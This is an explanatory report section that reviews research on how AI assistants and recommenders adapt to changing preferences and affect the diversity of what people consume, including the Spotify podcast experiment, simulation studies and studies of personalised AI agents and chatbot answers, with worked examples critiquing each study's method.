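HorizonBench, for which Li and colleagues ran their survey, simulates six months of conversation for each of 360 users. When a life event changes some of a user's preferences, she mentions the event but not the new preferences. The model must then pick the reply that suits her best from five options. Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models, choosing correctly 52.8% of the time. On average, 29.2% of the models' wrong answers matched the outdated preference, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly across the four wrong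 options.

These low scores are weaker evidence of poor updating than they appear. Accuracy was only 2.7 points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, so most errors must have another cause. Li and colleagues also kept only questions that five models had answered incorrectly without the conversation history, which makes the test unusually hard. A follow-up on 200 questions gives more direct evidence. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon saw only the relevant conversations and scored 27% and 58%. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points.

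*PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI system still relies on a short-term interest, such as planning a cruise, after it has expired. GPT-5.5 relied on the outdated interest in 25.7% of cases when it kept a written summary of the user, and in 51.4% when it used Mem0, which retrieves individual stored facts. The type of memory can therefore make a large difference, even with the same model. A system that retrieves individual facts can return one that matches the topic of a question but is no longer true.

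*Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (Dey, Das and colleagues, 2026) had eight models continue conversations in which a user's preference was settled, uncertain or revised. After a revision, 52% of replies still mainly acted on the old preference. The models took an acceptable approach in 47.9% of these cases, and GPT-5.4 did best with 68%. When they chose between ready-made replies instead, they picked an acceptable one 83.5% of the time. A multiple-choice benchmark may therefore overstate how well an assistant adapts in conversation.

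All these scores show whether a model used the new preference when asked, but not how long it would have taken to adapt. A benchmark could measure speed by repeating the question after each new piece of evidence. Because the users are simulated, these benchmarks can measure at most how fast the system adapts, not how fast real people change their behaviour.

### The Bubble Escape measure

Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Quantifying the Potential to Escape Filter Bubbles*, a paper from the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, ask a related question. If a person tries to broaden what she sees, does the recommender respond? Their measure, Bubble Escape Potential, works as follows:

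1. A language model plays 200 users, with tastes summarised from the histories of real people.
2. Instructions tell these simulated users to explore and to choose some items that don't match their tastes. They make choices over eight rounds, and the recommender retrains on those choices after each one.
3. The same 200 users start again with instructions to rely on the recommender, for another eight rounds.
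4. In each round, the researchers count the distinct categories recommended to each user, add up the counts, and divide the explorers' total by the reliant users' total. The score is the average of the eight ratios.

If explorers see 12 film genres on average and reliant users see 10, the ratio is 1.2. A ratio of 1 would mean exploring made no difference, and Feng and colleagues interpret lower ratios as a sign of more severe filter bubbles.

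The comparison is meant to distinguish a recommender that confines users from one that accurately models their preferences. A plain count of genres is low for someone who likes only thrillers, even if the recommender would readily show her something else. Each user's tastes are the same in both runs, so a narrow taste lowers both counts and largely cancels out in the ratio. The ratio should then reflect how the recommender responds to a change in behaviour.

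The published scores cast doubt on whether this works. A recommender that picked films at random scored 1.35, the highest of any tested on the film data. Random lists can't respond to what a user does, so the score should have been about 1. A likely reason is that the explorers also had instructions to be as active as possible. The recommendations came page by page, so explorers may have looked at more pages and therefore seen more films and more genres. Counting genres in equal numbers of films for both groups would test this.

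The ratio also doesn't measure total variety. A system that shows explorers 5 genres and reliant users 4 scores 1.25, so it looks better than one that shows them 12 and 10, which scores 1.2.

Feng and colleagues found that more accurate recommenders tended to have lower scores. TiCoSeRec, which learns from the order of a user's choices, included the film a user watched next in its top 20 about 26% of the time and scored 1.24. Replacing 30% of a recommender's list with random items lowered the score slightly, which the researchers took as evidence that mild randomness doesn't help people escape. Both findings depend on the ratio, so they may change if the number of films seen explains part of that ratio.

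The simulated users are a further limitation. They matched real people's likes and dislikes about 68% of the time and gave almost no one-star ratings. They also explored for all eight rounds, whereas a real person may give up sooner. And they could choose only from what the recommender showed them, while a real person can also search.

The score averages over rounds, so it measures how much exposure broadens but not how fast. To measure speed, the analyst could make a small change to the design and have the simulated users rely on the recommender for eight rounds before they start exploring. The analyst would then count the rounds from that switch until these users' lists were as varied as those of users who had explored from the start.

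### When one unusual action looks like a lasting change

A system can also adapt too easily. If Marta cooks a vegan dinner for a visiting friend and the assistant suggests tofu for the next month, it has treated one meal as a change in her preferences. The analyst can measure this by taking known exceptions, such as dinners with guests, and tracking how long the suggestions take to return to normal.

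Lim, Li and Stein (2026), in *AdaHome*, measured both faults in a smart-home assistant. They wrote 30 sequences of eight commands in which the user's preference stayed the same, changed permanently, or changed briefly and then changed back. They compared their system with one that retrieves past preferences and updates them whenever the user does something different.

| | Retrieval system | AdaHome |
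|---|---|---|
| Average delay before adapting to a lasting change | 2.0 turns | 2.6 turns |
| Lasting changes it adapted to | 30% | 100% |
| Return to the old preference after a brief deviation | 10% | 80% |

The retrieval system looks better on delay alone. But it adapted to fewer than a third of the lasting changes, and its average delay probably covers only those. It also rarely recovered from a brief deviation. The percentages are rough, since each would be based on about ten simulated sequences if the three patterns were equally common.

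AdaHome gives past commands less weight as they age, so that they lose half their weight in about seven days. A simplified version shows the trade-off between responsiveness and stability. Suppose someone has wanted bright lights every evening for months and then switches to dim ones, and past evenings lose half their weight every h evenings. After n dim evenings, these make up

1 − 2^(−n/h)

of the total weight. With a half-life of seven evenings, one dim evening counts for 9%, so the system ignores it, but a lasting change needs seven evenings to reach 50%. With a half-life of one evening, the system follows a lasting change the next day, but a single exception also reaches 50%. No choice of half-life avoids both faults, because on the first evening the two cases look identical.

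The best adaptation speed depends on how often preferences really change. Jiang and colleagues examined 1,554 sustained patterns of interest over 30 days of social media data. In 77% the interest kept recurring, in 13% it faded, in 8% it was new and growing, and in 1% it was a short burst. These results favour slower adaptation. One-off actions are probably far more common than 1%, since most of them would never form a sustained pattern.

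Some benchmarks may reward over-reaction. In one of Chao and colleagues' examples, a user who had settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during dry heat, and the answer counted as correct is that the user no longer lives in Portland. But the user might equally be on holiday, and an assistant that changed someone's home city on this evidence would often be wrong.

Asking the user can avoid the trade-off, since one answer may give the system as much information as seven evenings of behaviour. Dey and colleagues had participants choose between replies to a user whose preference had become uncertain. In 82% of choices, participants preferred a reply that asked for more information, checked whether the old preference still held, or offered options without committing to one. They preferred acting on the old preference in 8.5% and switching to a new one in 9.5%.

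## Finding out whether the system caused the change

Suppose the users of a meal-planning assistant cook from 6.0 effective cuisines in spring and 4.5 in autumn. Over the same months, a comparison group of similar people without the assistant goes from 6.0 to 5.0. The users' range shrank by 1.5, but the comparison group's shrank by 1.0 with no assistant involved, so the estimated effect of the assistant is

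(4.5 − 6.0) − (5.0 − 6.0) = −0.5.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that the users' range would also have shrunk by 1.0 without the assistant. Nobody can observe what the users would have cooked that autumn without it, so the best available check is to compare the two groups' trends in earlier periods. If, before the users installed the assistant, their range was already falling by 0.1 a month faster than the comparison group's, five more months of the same trend would produce the whole −0.5.

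The assumption often fails because people adopt a system for a reason. Someone who starts a job with late hours may install the assistant and give up slow-cooked dishes in the same week, while the comparison group keeps its old hours. The bias can also make the assistant look better than it is. If people tend to install it after an unusually repetitive month of cooking, their next month will probably be more varied with or without it.

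When the groups start at different levels, the estimated effect can also depend on whether the analyst compares absolute or percentage changes. Suppose users go from 8.0 to 6.4 and the comparison group goes from 4.0 to 3.2. Users fell by 0.8 more than the comparison group, which gives an effect of −0.8. But both groups lost a fifth of their range, so in percentage terms there is no effect. Unless the groups start at the same level, the analyst should report both results.

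The comparison condition also determines which effect the study measures. Comparing the assistant with no assistant measures the effect of everything it does, including showing six recipes to someone who might not have looked for any. Comparing it with a version that shows everyone the same six recipes measures the effect of personalisation alone. The two effects can have opposite signs, because a list of recipes may broaden what people cook while personalising the list narrows it.

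### Random assignment

If a coin toss decides who gets the assistant, new jobs and dull months are equally likely in both groups. Apart from the assistant's effect, the groups then differ only by chance, and a large enough sample keeps chance differences small. If effective numbers have a standard deviation of 1.5 across people, the experiment needs about 140 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. Adjusting for each person's earlier score reduces this to about 70 per group if scores in the two periods have a correlation of 0.72, as Spotify listeners' scores did in consecutive months.

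A company can rarely make people use an assistant, but it can choose at random whom to offer it to. The analyst then compares everyone who got the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who didn't. Suppose the behaviour measure averages 4.8 among people who got the offer and 5.0 among those who didn't, and 40% of those with an offer took it up. The effect on the people who took it up is −0.2 / 0.4 = −0.5, provided that the offer didn't affect those who ignored it and nobody got the assistant without an offer.

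People in a randomised trial can still affect one another. If Marta's flatmate is in the comparison group, he may still eat what her assistant orders. Many recommenders also learn from all their users, so a trial on 1% of users can't show what would happen once the recommender had influenced most of the behaviour it learns from.

### The Spotify podcast experiment

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues, 2020) analyses an experiment that Spotify ran from 18 April to 2 May 2019. The participants were 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never played or followed a podcast on Spotify. They all saw a row of ten podcasts, headed "Podcasts to Try", near the top of the app's home screen. For the treatment group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. Each user in the control group saw the ten most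 popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age bracket and country.

The experiment therefore compares close personalisation with crude personalisation, and can't show what either does relative to no recommendations. Spotify keeps some accounts out of all experiments on the home screen, and these never saw the row. Including them could have shown the effect relative to no recommendations, but Holtz and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

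| Outcome | Treatment compared with control |
|---|---|
| Podcast streams per user | +28.90% |
| Users who played at least one podcast | +36.33% |
| Entropy of podcast categories, listeners only | −11.51% |
| The same, for plays from the home screen | −17.70% |
| The same, for plays from the rest of the app | −3.31% |
| Entropy of podcast categories, all users | +21.16% |
| Between-person diversity, listeners only | +5.96% |

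Here, a listener is anyone who played at least one podcast during the two weeks. In the two rows on parts of the app, only podcasts played from that part count.

The 11.51% sounds larger than it is. In absolute terms, entropy was about 0.07 lower, which corresponds to about 7% fewer effective categories.

Part of the difference may also come from how many categories each podcast had. Spotify had 13 categories, and when a podcast belonged to several, Holtz and colleagues divided each play equally among them. Someone who played only one episode of "World's Best Parents", which had four categories, would have an effective number of 4. Someone who played four episodes of a true-crime show with one category would have an effective number of 1. Such cases matter because people played so little. The control group averaged only 0.077 streams per user, so at least 92% of its members played nothing.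 Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the fall in entropy comes from treatment users choosing podcasts with fewer categories.

The rise in between-person diversity may partly result from the fall in individual diversity, because the measure depends on how far each listener's mix of categories is from the average mix. Someone who plays a single category is usually further from that average than someone who plays several. So the score can rise when people become narrower, even if their tastes differ no more than before.

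### Who counts as a listener

The table gives two opposite results for individual entropy. Among all users it rose by 21.16%, mostly because personalisation led more people to try podcasts, and people who played nothing have an entropy of zero. Holtz and colleagues therefore focused on listeners, but this loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the treatment affected who became a listener.

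Suppose that in each group of 100 users, ten people would play podcasts whichever list they saw, and each has an entropy of 0.6. In the treatment group, the personalised list also attracts four people who wouldn't otherwise have listened. They sample very little and have an entropy of 0.2. The average among listeners is then 0.6 in the control group and (10 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.2) / 14, or 0.49, in the treatment group. The treatment average is 19% lower, although nobody's listening became less varied.

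Holtz and colleagues say plainly that their comparison of listeners isn't causal. To address the problem, they try to estimate the effect on "always-takers", the people who would have played a podcast with either list. They call people who would do so only with the personalised list "compliers", and those who wouldn't with either list "never-takers". The method has three steps:

1. They assume that the personalised list never puts off anyone who would have listened with the popular one. All listeners in the control group are then always-takers.
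2. The listeners in the treatment group are a mixture of always-takers and compliers. For each one, they estimate the probability of being an always-taker from gender, age bracket and the age of the account.
3. They weight the treatment group's listeners by these probabilities and compare them with the control group's listeners.

Entropy among always-takers was 0.070 lower with the personalised list (95% confidence interval 0.062 to 0.076). They also played 0.082 fewer podcasts on average, so the overall rise in streams came from the compliers.

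This is weaker support than it seems. The method assumes that always-takers and compliers of the same gender, age bracket and account age would have the same average entropy in the treatment group. But two women of 30 who joined Spotify in the same month can differ greatly in how much they like podcasts. If those three facts barely predict who is an always-taker, the weights will be nearly equal and the weighted result will be close to the unweighted one, as it was here (0.070 compared with 0.071). The method's first assumption is also doubtful, since a famous show in the popular list might attract someone whom ten well-matched but obscure shows wouldn't. It is still most likely that personalisation made podcast listening somewhat less varied, but the experiment doesn't establish by how much.

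### What two weeks can show

The trial didn't test the feedback loop, because nobody saw recommendations from this row that had adapted to their own podcast listening. Spotify computed each person's ten recommendations beforehand, didn't update them, and hid the row as soon as the person had played or followed any podcast. All the users were also new to podcasts on Spotify, so they had no earlier range there that could have shrunk. Treatment users still ended up with less varied listening than they would have had with the popular list, which this report counts as narrowing.

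Holtz and colleagues followed the same users until 17 July. The differences between the groups shrank quickly after the trial ended, and some disappeared. They conclude that brief exposure to personalised recommendations doesn't change long-term listening. That is reasonable for the first few weeks, but in late May Spotify gave the personalised row to everyone, including the former control group, so there was no longer a group without it to compare against. Neither the original effect nor its fading shows what two years of personalised suggestions would do, and Holtz and colleagues say they couldn't measure the effects of long-term exposure.

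### Other field experiments

Holtz and colleagues contrast their results with a randomised experiment in online retail that Lee and Hosanagar published in 2019. In that experiment, introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or increased it, but made total sales less varied. For example, suppose four customers each buy a different product, A, B, C or D. If a recommender leads each of them to buy both A and B instead, each customer's purchases become more varied, but the shop sells two products instead of four.

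Holtz and colleagues cite another experiment, by Claussen, Peukert and Sen, in which personalisation on a news site reduced the variety of what individuals read. Variety also fell in parts of the site that weren't personalised.

A smaller experiment illustrates why an analyst should record what people choose. In *More of the Same?*, Kasangu, Starke and Trattner randomly gave 166 people a news feed with either 70% or 30% of articles similar to ones they had saved two days earlier. People with the more similar feed said 71% of the articles were familiar, compared with 36% in the other group. Both groups rated the diversity of their feed almost identically, at 3.80 and 3.82 out of 5. So people may not notice a large difference in how closely a feed follows their past choices. The experiment counted clicks but didn't measure how varied the clicked articles were, so it can't show whether anyone's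 reading narrowed.

### Withdrawing personalisation and bringing it back

An analyst with only one user can't assign people to groups, but can assign periods. Suppose Marta agrees to an experiment of six four-week blocks. In three blocks, chosen at random, the assistant personalises her six recipes. In the other three it picks them without using her profile. Her effective numbers are:

| Block | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
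|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalisation | Off | On | On | Off | On | Off |
| Effective number of cuisines | 4.4 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 |

The averages are 3.7 with personalisation and 4.6 without it. There are 20 ways to choose three blocks out of six, so if personalisation made no difference, the three lowest scores would fall in exactly the three personalised blocks 5% of the time. Bringing personalisation back matters as much as withdrawing it, because a single change from on to off could coincide with the start of summer. A coincidence is less likely if her range changes each time personalisation is switched on or off, over several switches.

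Effects can carry over from one block to the next. After a month of bean recipes, Marta may keep cooking beans because her cupboard is full of them, so the analyst might leave out the first week of each block. Effects can also carry over through the profile. If the assistant keeps learning while personalisation is off, her more varied dinners will enter the profile, and the next personalised block will start from a broader profile. Freezing the profile prevents this but also removes the feedback loop from the test. Marta will probably also notice which version she has, and may cook differently because of it.

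The design works poorly for slow or lasting effects. If her range doesn't recover when personalisation stops, the assistant may never have affected it, or two years of suggestions may have changed her habits so much that they don't change back in four weeks. To distinguish these explanations, the analyst needs to compare her with people who never had personalised suggestions.

### Comparing self-initiated with system-led actions

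Many logs already record whether the person or the system started each action, so the two kinds of action can be compared, although the system may not be the cause of any difference between them. Anderson and colleagues made this comparison using July 2019 data on more than 100 million Spotify users. They calculated a generalist-specialist score for each person's self-initiated listening and another for their system-led listening. For the vast majority of users, the system-led listening was less diverse.

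Self-selection could produce this result even if the system had no effect. Suppose someone starts a jazz station when she wants an hour of jazz, and uses the search bar when she wants something else. Her system-led listening will be all jazz. If Spotify removed the stations, she might search for jazz instead and hear the same range of music. Anderson and colleagues suggest this explanation, along with the possibility that recommendations push people towards less diverse listening.

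Even without self-selection, comparing the variety of a listener's own choices with the variety of what a station plays her doesn't measure narrowing. Suppose she picks five pop songs and five rock songs, and the station plays her five jazz songs that she would never have looked for. The effective number of genres is 2 for her own choices and 1 for the station's, but 3 for everything she heard. The station broadened her listening even though its songs were less varied than the ones she picked.

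The split is more useful inside an experiment, where an analyst can compare the self-initiated actions of people with and without personalisation. Holtz and colleagues came close to this by comparing plays from outside the home screen, where the experiment didn't change what anyone saw. For these plays, listeners in the treatment group had 3.31% lower entropy, which the paper interprets as a sign that recommendations may affect what people seek out for themselves. A simpler explanation is that someone who found a podcast on the home screen opened the next episode from her library. That play counts as coming from another part of the app, even though the recommendation led to it. The figure also covers only people who played something from those parts, so it has the same problem as the main result.

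### Comparing different users

Comparisons between heavy and light users of a system cost little to run and often cover long periods, but the two groups may have differed from the start. One example is a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens by Nguyen and colleagues. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) summarises the study as finding that users watched increasingly similar films over time even when recommendations didn't guide their choices, and that this narrowing was less likely among users who followed recommendations.

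People's range of films narrowed at least as much when they didn't follow recommendations, so someone who looked only at those who did might have blamed the recommender for the decline. But the comparison doesn't establish that recommendations protected anyone's range, because film lovers may be both more willing to follow recommendations and slower to settle into one kind of film.

Villermet, Poiroux and colleagues (2021), in *Follow the guides*, studied 8,639 paying subscribers of the French music service Deezer throughout 2019. They grouped subscribers by how they found their music: through algorithms, through playlists from Deezer's editors, or by themselves. Their main measure was the number of different songs a person played divided by that person's total number of plays. It averaged 0.28 for the most self-directed listeners and between 0.38 and 0.41 for the other three groups, so the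 people who relied least on recommendations repeated songs the most. The direction of cause is again unclear, because people who are happy replaying songs they love have less reason to seek recommendations than people who bore easily.

Deezer's algorithmic recommendations leaned towards less popular artists, while its editors' playlists leaned towards popular ones. A study that combines the two as "recommended" music could find an effect in either direction, or none, depending on how much of each it includes.

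Following the same people over time rules out stable differences between them as an explanation, but not other changes in their lives. Anderson and colleagues found that Spotify users whose listening became more diverse between July 2018 and July 2019 ended with a larger share of self-initiated listening than those whose listening became less diverse. Relying less on recommendations may have broadened their taste, but a new friend who introduced them to more music could have both broadened their taste and given them a reason to search.

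### Simulations

A simulation can run the same population with and without a recommender, which no study of real people can do. Its results depend on the rules for how simulated people choose, so simulations are best for finding out whether a mechanism could narrow behaviour.

Aridor and colleagues built a model in which people narrow their choices even without recommendations. People in the model don't know how much they will like an item until they try it, and liking one leads them to expect to like similar ones. Suppose four dishes form a ring, each with two neighbours and one opposite, and Marta initially expects a value of 0 from all of them. She tries one and finds its value is 0.5. If neighbouring dishes have a correlation of 0.5, she now expects 0.25 from the two neighbours and 0.125 from the opposite dish, so she tries a neighbour next, and each success keeps her in the same part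 of the ring.

She may also stay near the first dish if she dislikes it. If its value is −0.5, she expects −0.25 from its neighbours and −0.125 from the opposite dish. But tasting the first dish has taught her more about its neighbours than about the opposite dish, so the neighbours feel less risky. If she dislikes risk enough, she will choose a neighbour even though she expects to enjoy it less.

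The full simulation had 200 items, of which each person tried 20. People given recommendations learned how much others generally valued each item, which gave them a reason to try items unlike those they had already tried. Each person therefore chose a wider range of items than without recommendations, but people's choices also became more alike, because everyone received the same information. Less variety didn't necessarily make people worse off in this model. Among people without recommendations who were indifferent to risk, those with more varied choices tended to be less satisfied, because much of their variety came from trying something different after a disappointing item.

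The model predicts a fall over time even without a recommender, which supports the need for a comparison group. It is weak evidence that real recommenders broaden behaviour, because its recommender has exact information from the start about what people generally value and reports it accurately. The model therefore includes no feedback loop and no incentive to promote anything.

Anwar and colleagues simulated 1,000 users who each consumed one item per round for 100 rounds. Recommenders that learned from past consumption made users' consumption much less different from one another's, but hardly changed the average diversity of what each user consumed. These recommenders drew everyone towards items near the most common taste, which widened the range consumed by people with unusual tastes and narrowed it for people with typical tastes. These opposite changes largely cancelled out in the average,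 so a researcher who measured only the average could find no effect even though many people's consumption had narrowed.

The effect also depended on the kind of information users received. When the simulated system showed users the true quality of each item, they consumed a wider range of items than they did without recommendations. When it showed them the true genre instead, they kept closer to their own taste and consumed a narrower range than they did without any information.

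In the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues, described earlier, individual users who took more recommendations ended up with more varied listening on the Last.fm music data, with all eight recommenders tested. On the Amazon purchase data the changes were small, and with some recommenders diversity dipped slightly when users took an intermediate share of recommendations.

The collective results differed more. On Amazon, total purchases generally became more concentrated as users took more recommendations. With a recommender called SpectralCF, the Gini coefficient across all items rose from 0.71 to 0.95. With SpectralCF and two other recommenders, the average overlap between two users' purchases more than doubled. On Last.fm, concentration changed little and overlap rose by at most about 15%.

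Part of this difference comes from the data. The Amazon simulation had 1,021 users and 1,448 items, so users' purchases could easily overlap, whereas the Last.fm simulation had 366 users and 9,254 artists. The recommenders also behaved differently on the two datasets. In tests before the simulation, SpectralCF covered about 2% of items on Amazon but 57% on Last.fm. The three recommenders that later caused the most overlap on Amazon covered only 2%, 4% and 7% of its items, while the other five covered 39% to 71%. A recommender that suggests the same few products to everyone is likely to make purchases more alike, so checking its coverage is an easy first test.

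### Where the disagreements come from

| Study | What it compared | Individual variety with more recommendation or personalisation | Variety between people or in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtz and colleagues | Personalised and popular podcasts | Lower | Higher |
| Lee and Hosanagar | Shopping with and without a recommender | Same or higher | Lower |
| Nguyen and colleagues | People who did and didn't follow film recommendations | Fell less over time | – |
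| Anderson and colleagues | System-led and self-initiated listening | Lower | – |
| Villermet and colleagues | Listeners who find music in different ways | Higher (fewer repeats) | – |
| Aridor and colleagues | Simulated users with and without recommendations | Higher | Lower |
| Anwar and colleagues | Simulated users with and without recommendations | About the same | Lower |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Simulated users who take more or fewer recommendations | Higher for music, little change for shopping | Lower for shopping, little change for music |

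The two large field experiments probably conflict in large part because they used different comparison conditions. Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict to differences in measures, algorithms and settings, and note that earlier research usually measured how sales are spread over products instead of over categories. But the conflict remained when they measured how plays were spread over individual podcasts. Personalisation lowered the Gini coefficient of plays across the top 1,000 podcasts from 0.692 to 0.642, so total listening became more varied, whereas total sales in the retail experiment became less varied. The Spotify control group saw the ten most popular podcasts for their demographic group, which concentrates listening on a few shows, and almost any personalised list would spread it more widely. A shop with no recommender doesn't concentrate sales in this way, so adding one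 that favours popular products can make sales less varied.

The two observational studies of music streaming differ mainly in what they measure. Someone who plays the same 50 songs from ten genres all year scores low on the Deezer measure because she repeats songs so often, but her listening counts as diverse on Spotify's measure because the songs are dissimilar. Self-directed listening can therefore be more repetitive and also spread across more dissimilar songs, so both studies may be right. The measure also matters in Barlacchi and colleagues' results, since their individual score ignores how many items a person consumes. They conclude that the gain with SpectralCF on Last.fm came from people redistributing their listening within their existing collection rather than exploring.

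The simulations by Aridor and Anwar reach different conclusions about individuals because they make different assumptions. Aridor and colleagues' simulated people learn from each item they try, so their choices narrow even without recommendations, and recommendations can counteract this. Anwar and colleagues' simulated users have fixed impressions of every item, so trying one teaches them nothing about similar ones. Which model is closer to reality depends on the setting. A person learns much more about a director's other films from seeing one than about toasters from buying a kettle.

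## What AI agents and chatbots have been found to do to diversity

In the field experiments on recommenders, people made the final choice themselves. When an agent chooses for them, the range of its picks determines the range of what they watch, read or eat. *The Basic B**** Effect* (Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues, 2025) measured that range in two studies, comparing personalised agents, which received a description of a person, with generic agents, which received none.

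### Choosing between pages a person already follows

Study 1 used data from myPersonality, a Facebook app that ran from 2007 to 2012. For each of 1,000 US users, the researchers drew 100 pages that the user followed, such as pages for musicians, newspapers and hobbies, and split them into 50 random pairs. They had the language model GPT-4o pick one page from each pair. For the personalised agent, they gave the model the user's age and gender, ten other pages the user followed, and a 20-line summary of the user's status updates. As a baseline, they picked one page from each pair at random.

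They measured variety in two ways. Topical diversity is the entropy of the pages' categories, such as sports or music. For psychological diversity, they averaged the personality scores of each page's followers and calculated how much those averages varied across the chosen pages. A set scores high if some of its pages attract extraverts and others attract introverts.

The personalised agent's sets scored lower than the random ones on both topical diversity (d = −0.31) and psychological diversity (d = −0.09). Cohen's d expresses a difference in standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the personalised agent's average set falls at about the 38th percentile of the random sets for topical diversity and the 46th for psychological diversity. The generic agent lowered topical diversity by less (d = −0.21) and raised psychological diversity (d = 0.12).

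The random baseline makes these results hard to interpret. Suppose Marta follows 80 food pages and 20 travel pages, and an agent repeatedly chooses between two of them. Random picks would be about 80% food, an effective number of 1.65 categories. An agent that chooses food whenever it can would pick it 96% of the time, because only 4% of pairs contain two travel pages, and the effective number would fall to 1.18. But Marta might have made the same choices from those pairs, and the agent would then look narrow even though it reproduced her choices perfectly. Any consistent rule that favours what is already common will look narrower than chance. A rule that favours the rarer kind can look broader. For example, an agent that chooses travel whenever it can would pick it 36% of the time, for an effective number of 1.92.

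Matz and colleagues say that the baseline isn't meant to reconstruct how users decided. Comparing the two agents is more informative, since both apply some rule and only one has a profile. The personalised agent scored about 0.1 standard deviations lower on topical diversity and 0.2 lower on psychological diversity, so the profile seems to have narrowed its picks slightly. Because users already followed every page on offer, the study can't show whether either agent would have introduced them to anything new.

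### Comparing agents with people's own choices

Study 2 used people's real decisions as the baseline instead of a random one. The researchers built catalogues of 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts, and 348 people chose 10 to 15 items from each. Agents running on GPT-5-mini then picked the same number of items from the same catalogues. The personalised agent worked from a 20-line summary of the person's ChatGPT history.

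The personalised agent's picks were less psychologically diverse than people's own choices (d = −0.18) and about as topically diverse (d = −0.02, not statistically significant). The generic agent's picks were more varied than people's on both measures (d = 0.29 for each). This is not very surprising, because people tend to prefer certain genres, and an agent that knows nothing about a person has little reason to favour one.

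The researchers also drew random items from the catalogues, which allows a check on Study 1. People's own choices were 0.41 standard deviations below the random draws on topical diversity, and the personalised agent's were 0.43 below. Compared only with the random draws, the agent would have seemed to narrow the range of topics considerably, even though its choices were about as diverse as those people made unaided. The gap between random and chosen items would probably be smaller in Study 1, where the random picks came from pages the user already liked.

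"Psychological diversity" also means different things in the two studies. The researchers had no personality data for the items in Study 2, so they measured it as the average distance between embeddings of the items' descriptions. The d of −0.18 therefore means that the descriptions of the agent's picks were somewhat more alike than those of the person's picks, a similarity that may or may not be related to personality.

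Study 2 also contains a small randomised test of people's behaviour. Participants saw the items in random order, in an order ChatGPT chose for a general audience, or in an order it personalised for them. The order made no significant difference to either kind of diversity in what they chose. Everyone could see all 150 items, so personalisation changed only how prominent each item was. Personalised ordering may matter more in a catalogue of a million films, where few people scroll far.

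### Picking one item at a time

Matz and colleagues next varied how the agents worked. Some agents picked all the items at once and others picked them one by one. Personalised agents received the ChatGPT summary, the items the person had just chosen from that catalogue, or both. The table shows the difference in variety between each agent's picks and people's own choices, in standard deviations. Negative values mean the agent's picks were less varied, and "n.s." marks differences that are not statistically significant.

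| What the agent knew | All at once: psychological | All at once: topical | One at a time: psychological | One at a time: topical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (generic) | +0.29 | +0.29 | −0.15 | −0.80 |
| ChatGPT summary | −0.18 | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.42 | −0.16 |
| The person's own picks | −0.29 | −0.04 (n.s.) | −1.04 | −1.58 |
| Both | +0.03 (n.s.) | −0.02 (n.s.) | −0.65 | −0.83 |

Picking one item at a time made every agent's choices less varied. Suppose someone prefers thrillers on 60% of evenings and comedies on 40%. An agent that has to name 12 films together can include seven thrillers and five comedies. If it has to pick the single best film 12 times, it may well name 12 thrillers, since a thriller is the better guess every time. The prompts made this worse for the generic agent and the one with only the ChatGPT summary, because they didn't show these agents their earlier picks,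 so the agents couldn't balance them.

The agents that knew the person's own picks narrowed most, probably partly because they treated their own selections as evidence of the person's taste. After each choice, the researchers added the new item to the list of things the person had "previously chosen". This created the same feedback loop as in Marta's bean recipes, but within a single session. The comparison with people isn't exactly like for like, because these agents had to choose from what remained after the researchers had removed the person's own picks.

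In this table, personalisation did not always reduce variety. When the agents chose everything at once, the agent with the ChatGPT summary made less varied choices than the generic agent on both measures. When they chose one item at a time, its choices were more varied in topic than the generic agent's, by 0.64 standard deviations. Tests in which an agent plans a whole week of dinners could therefore easily miss narrowing in a product that orders one dinner each evening.

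### People with wide and narrow tastes

An agent can match people's variety on average while narrowing some people's range and widening others', as the recommenders in Anwar and colleagues' simulations did. Something similar may have happened in Study 2. Matz and colleagues checked whether people with more varied choices also received more varied lists from their agents, and found little sign of it for most of the personalised agents. The clearest exception was the agent that saw the person's own picks and chose everything at once. The weak match may be partly noise, because 10 to 15 items give only a rough estimate of anyone's range. Even so, the average difference of −0.02 in topical diversity doesn't rule out narrowing among people with the widest tastes.

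None of the participants watched, read or listened to anything as a result of an agent's choice, and the researchers didn't follow them afterwards, so both studies measure what agents would choose, not how people change. Matz went further in CBS News' *AI could make people dull, one scientist fears. Here's why*, saying that AI "homogenizes decisions, and we all get the same output". That fits the generic agents, which strongly favoured popular items, but the personalised agents in Study 2 mostly picked less popular items than people did.

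The studies also do not show how much people would delegate, how often they would override the agent, or whether they would become less adventurous in the choices they still made themselves.

### Narrow answers

Chatbots can also limit what people see without choosing anything for them. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, compared 27 language models with Google search on 155 topics. The researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests about each topic, broke the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims, and grouped claims with the same meaning. They then calculated exp(H), the effective number of different claims.

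The researchers compared sources at equal coverage, which is the estimated probability that the next claim from a source would be of a kind already in the sample. Coverage is roughly one minus the share of claims that appear only once, so if 200 of 1,000 claims appear once, coverage is about 80%. The researchers cut each model's sample down to the lowest coverage that any model had reached. Comparing equal numbers of claims would have favoured the less varied sources, because the sample would have missed a large share of a varied source's rarer claims.

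Every model was less varied than the search results. Google's top 40 pages contained an average of 3,110 effective claims per topic, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Search was therefore 18.7% more varied than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 15.7% less varied than search. NDTV mistakenly reported that GPT-5 was at least 18.7% less varied. The true gap is probably larger than measured, because the sample of search results often had lower coverage than the models' samples. The gap may also have changed since GPT-5's release in 2025, as newer models in most families were more varied than older ones.

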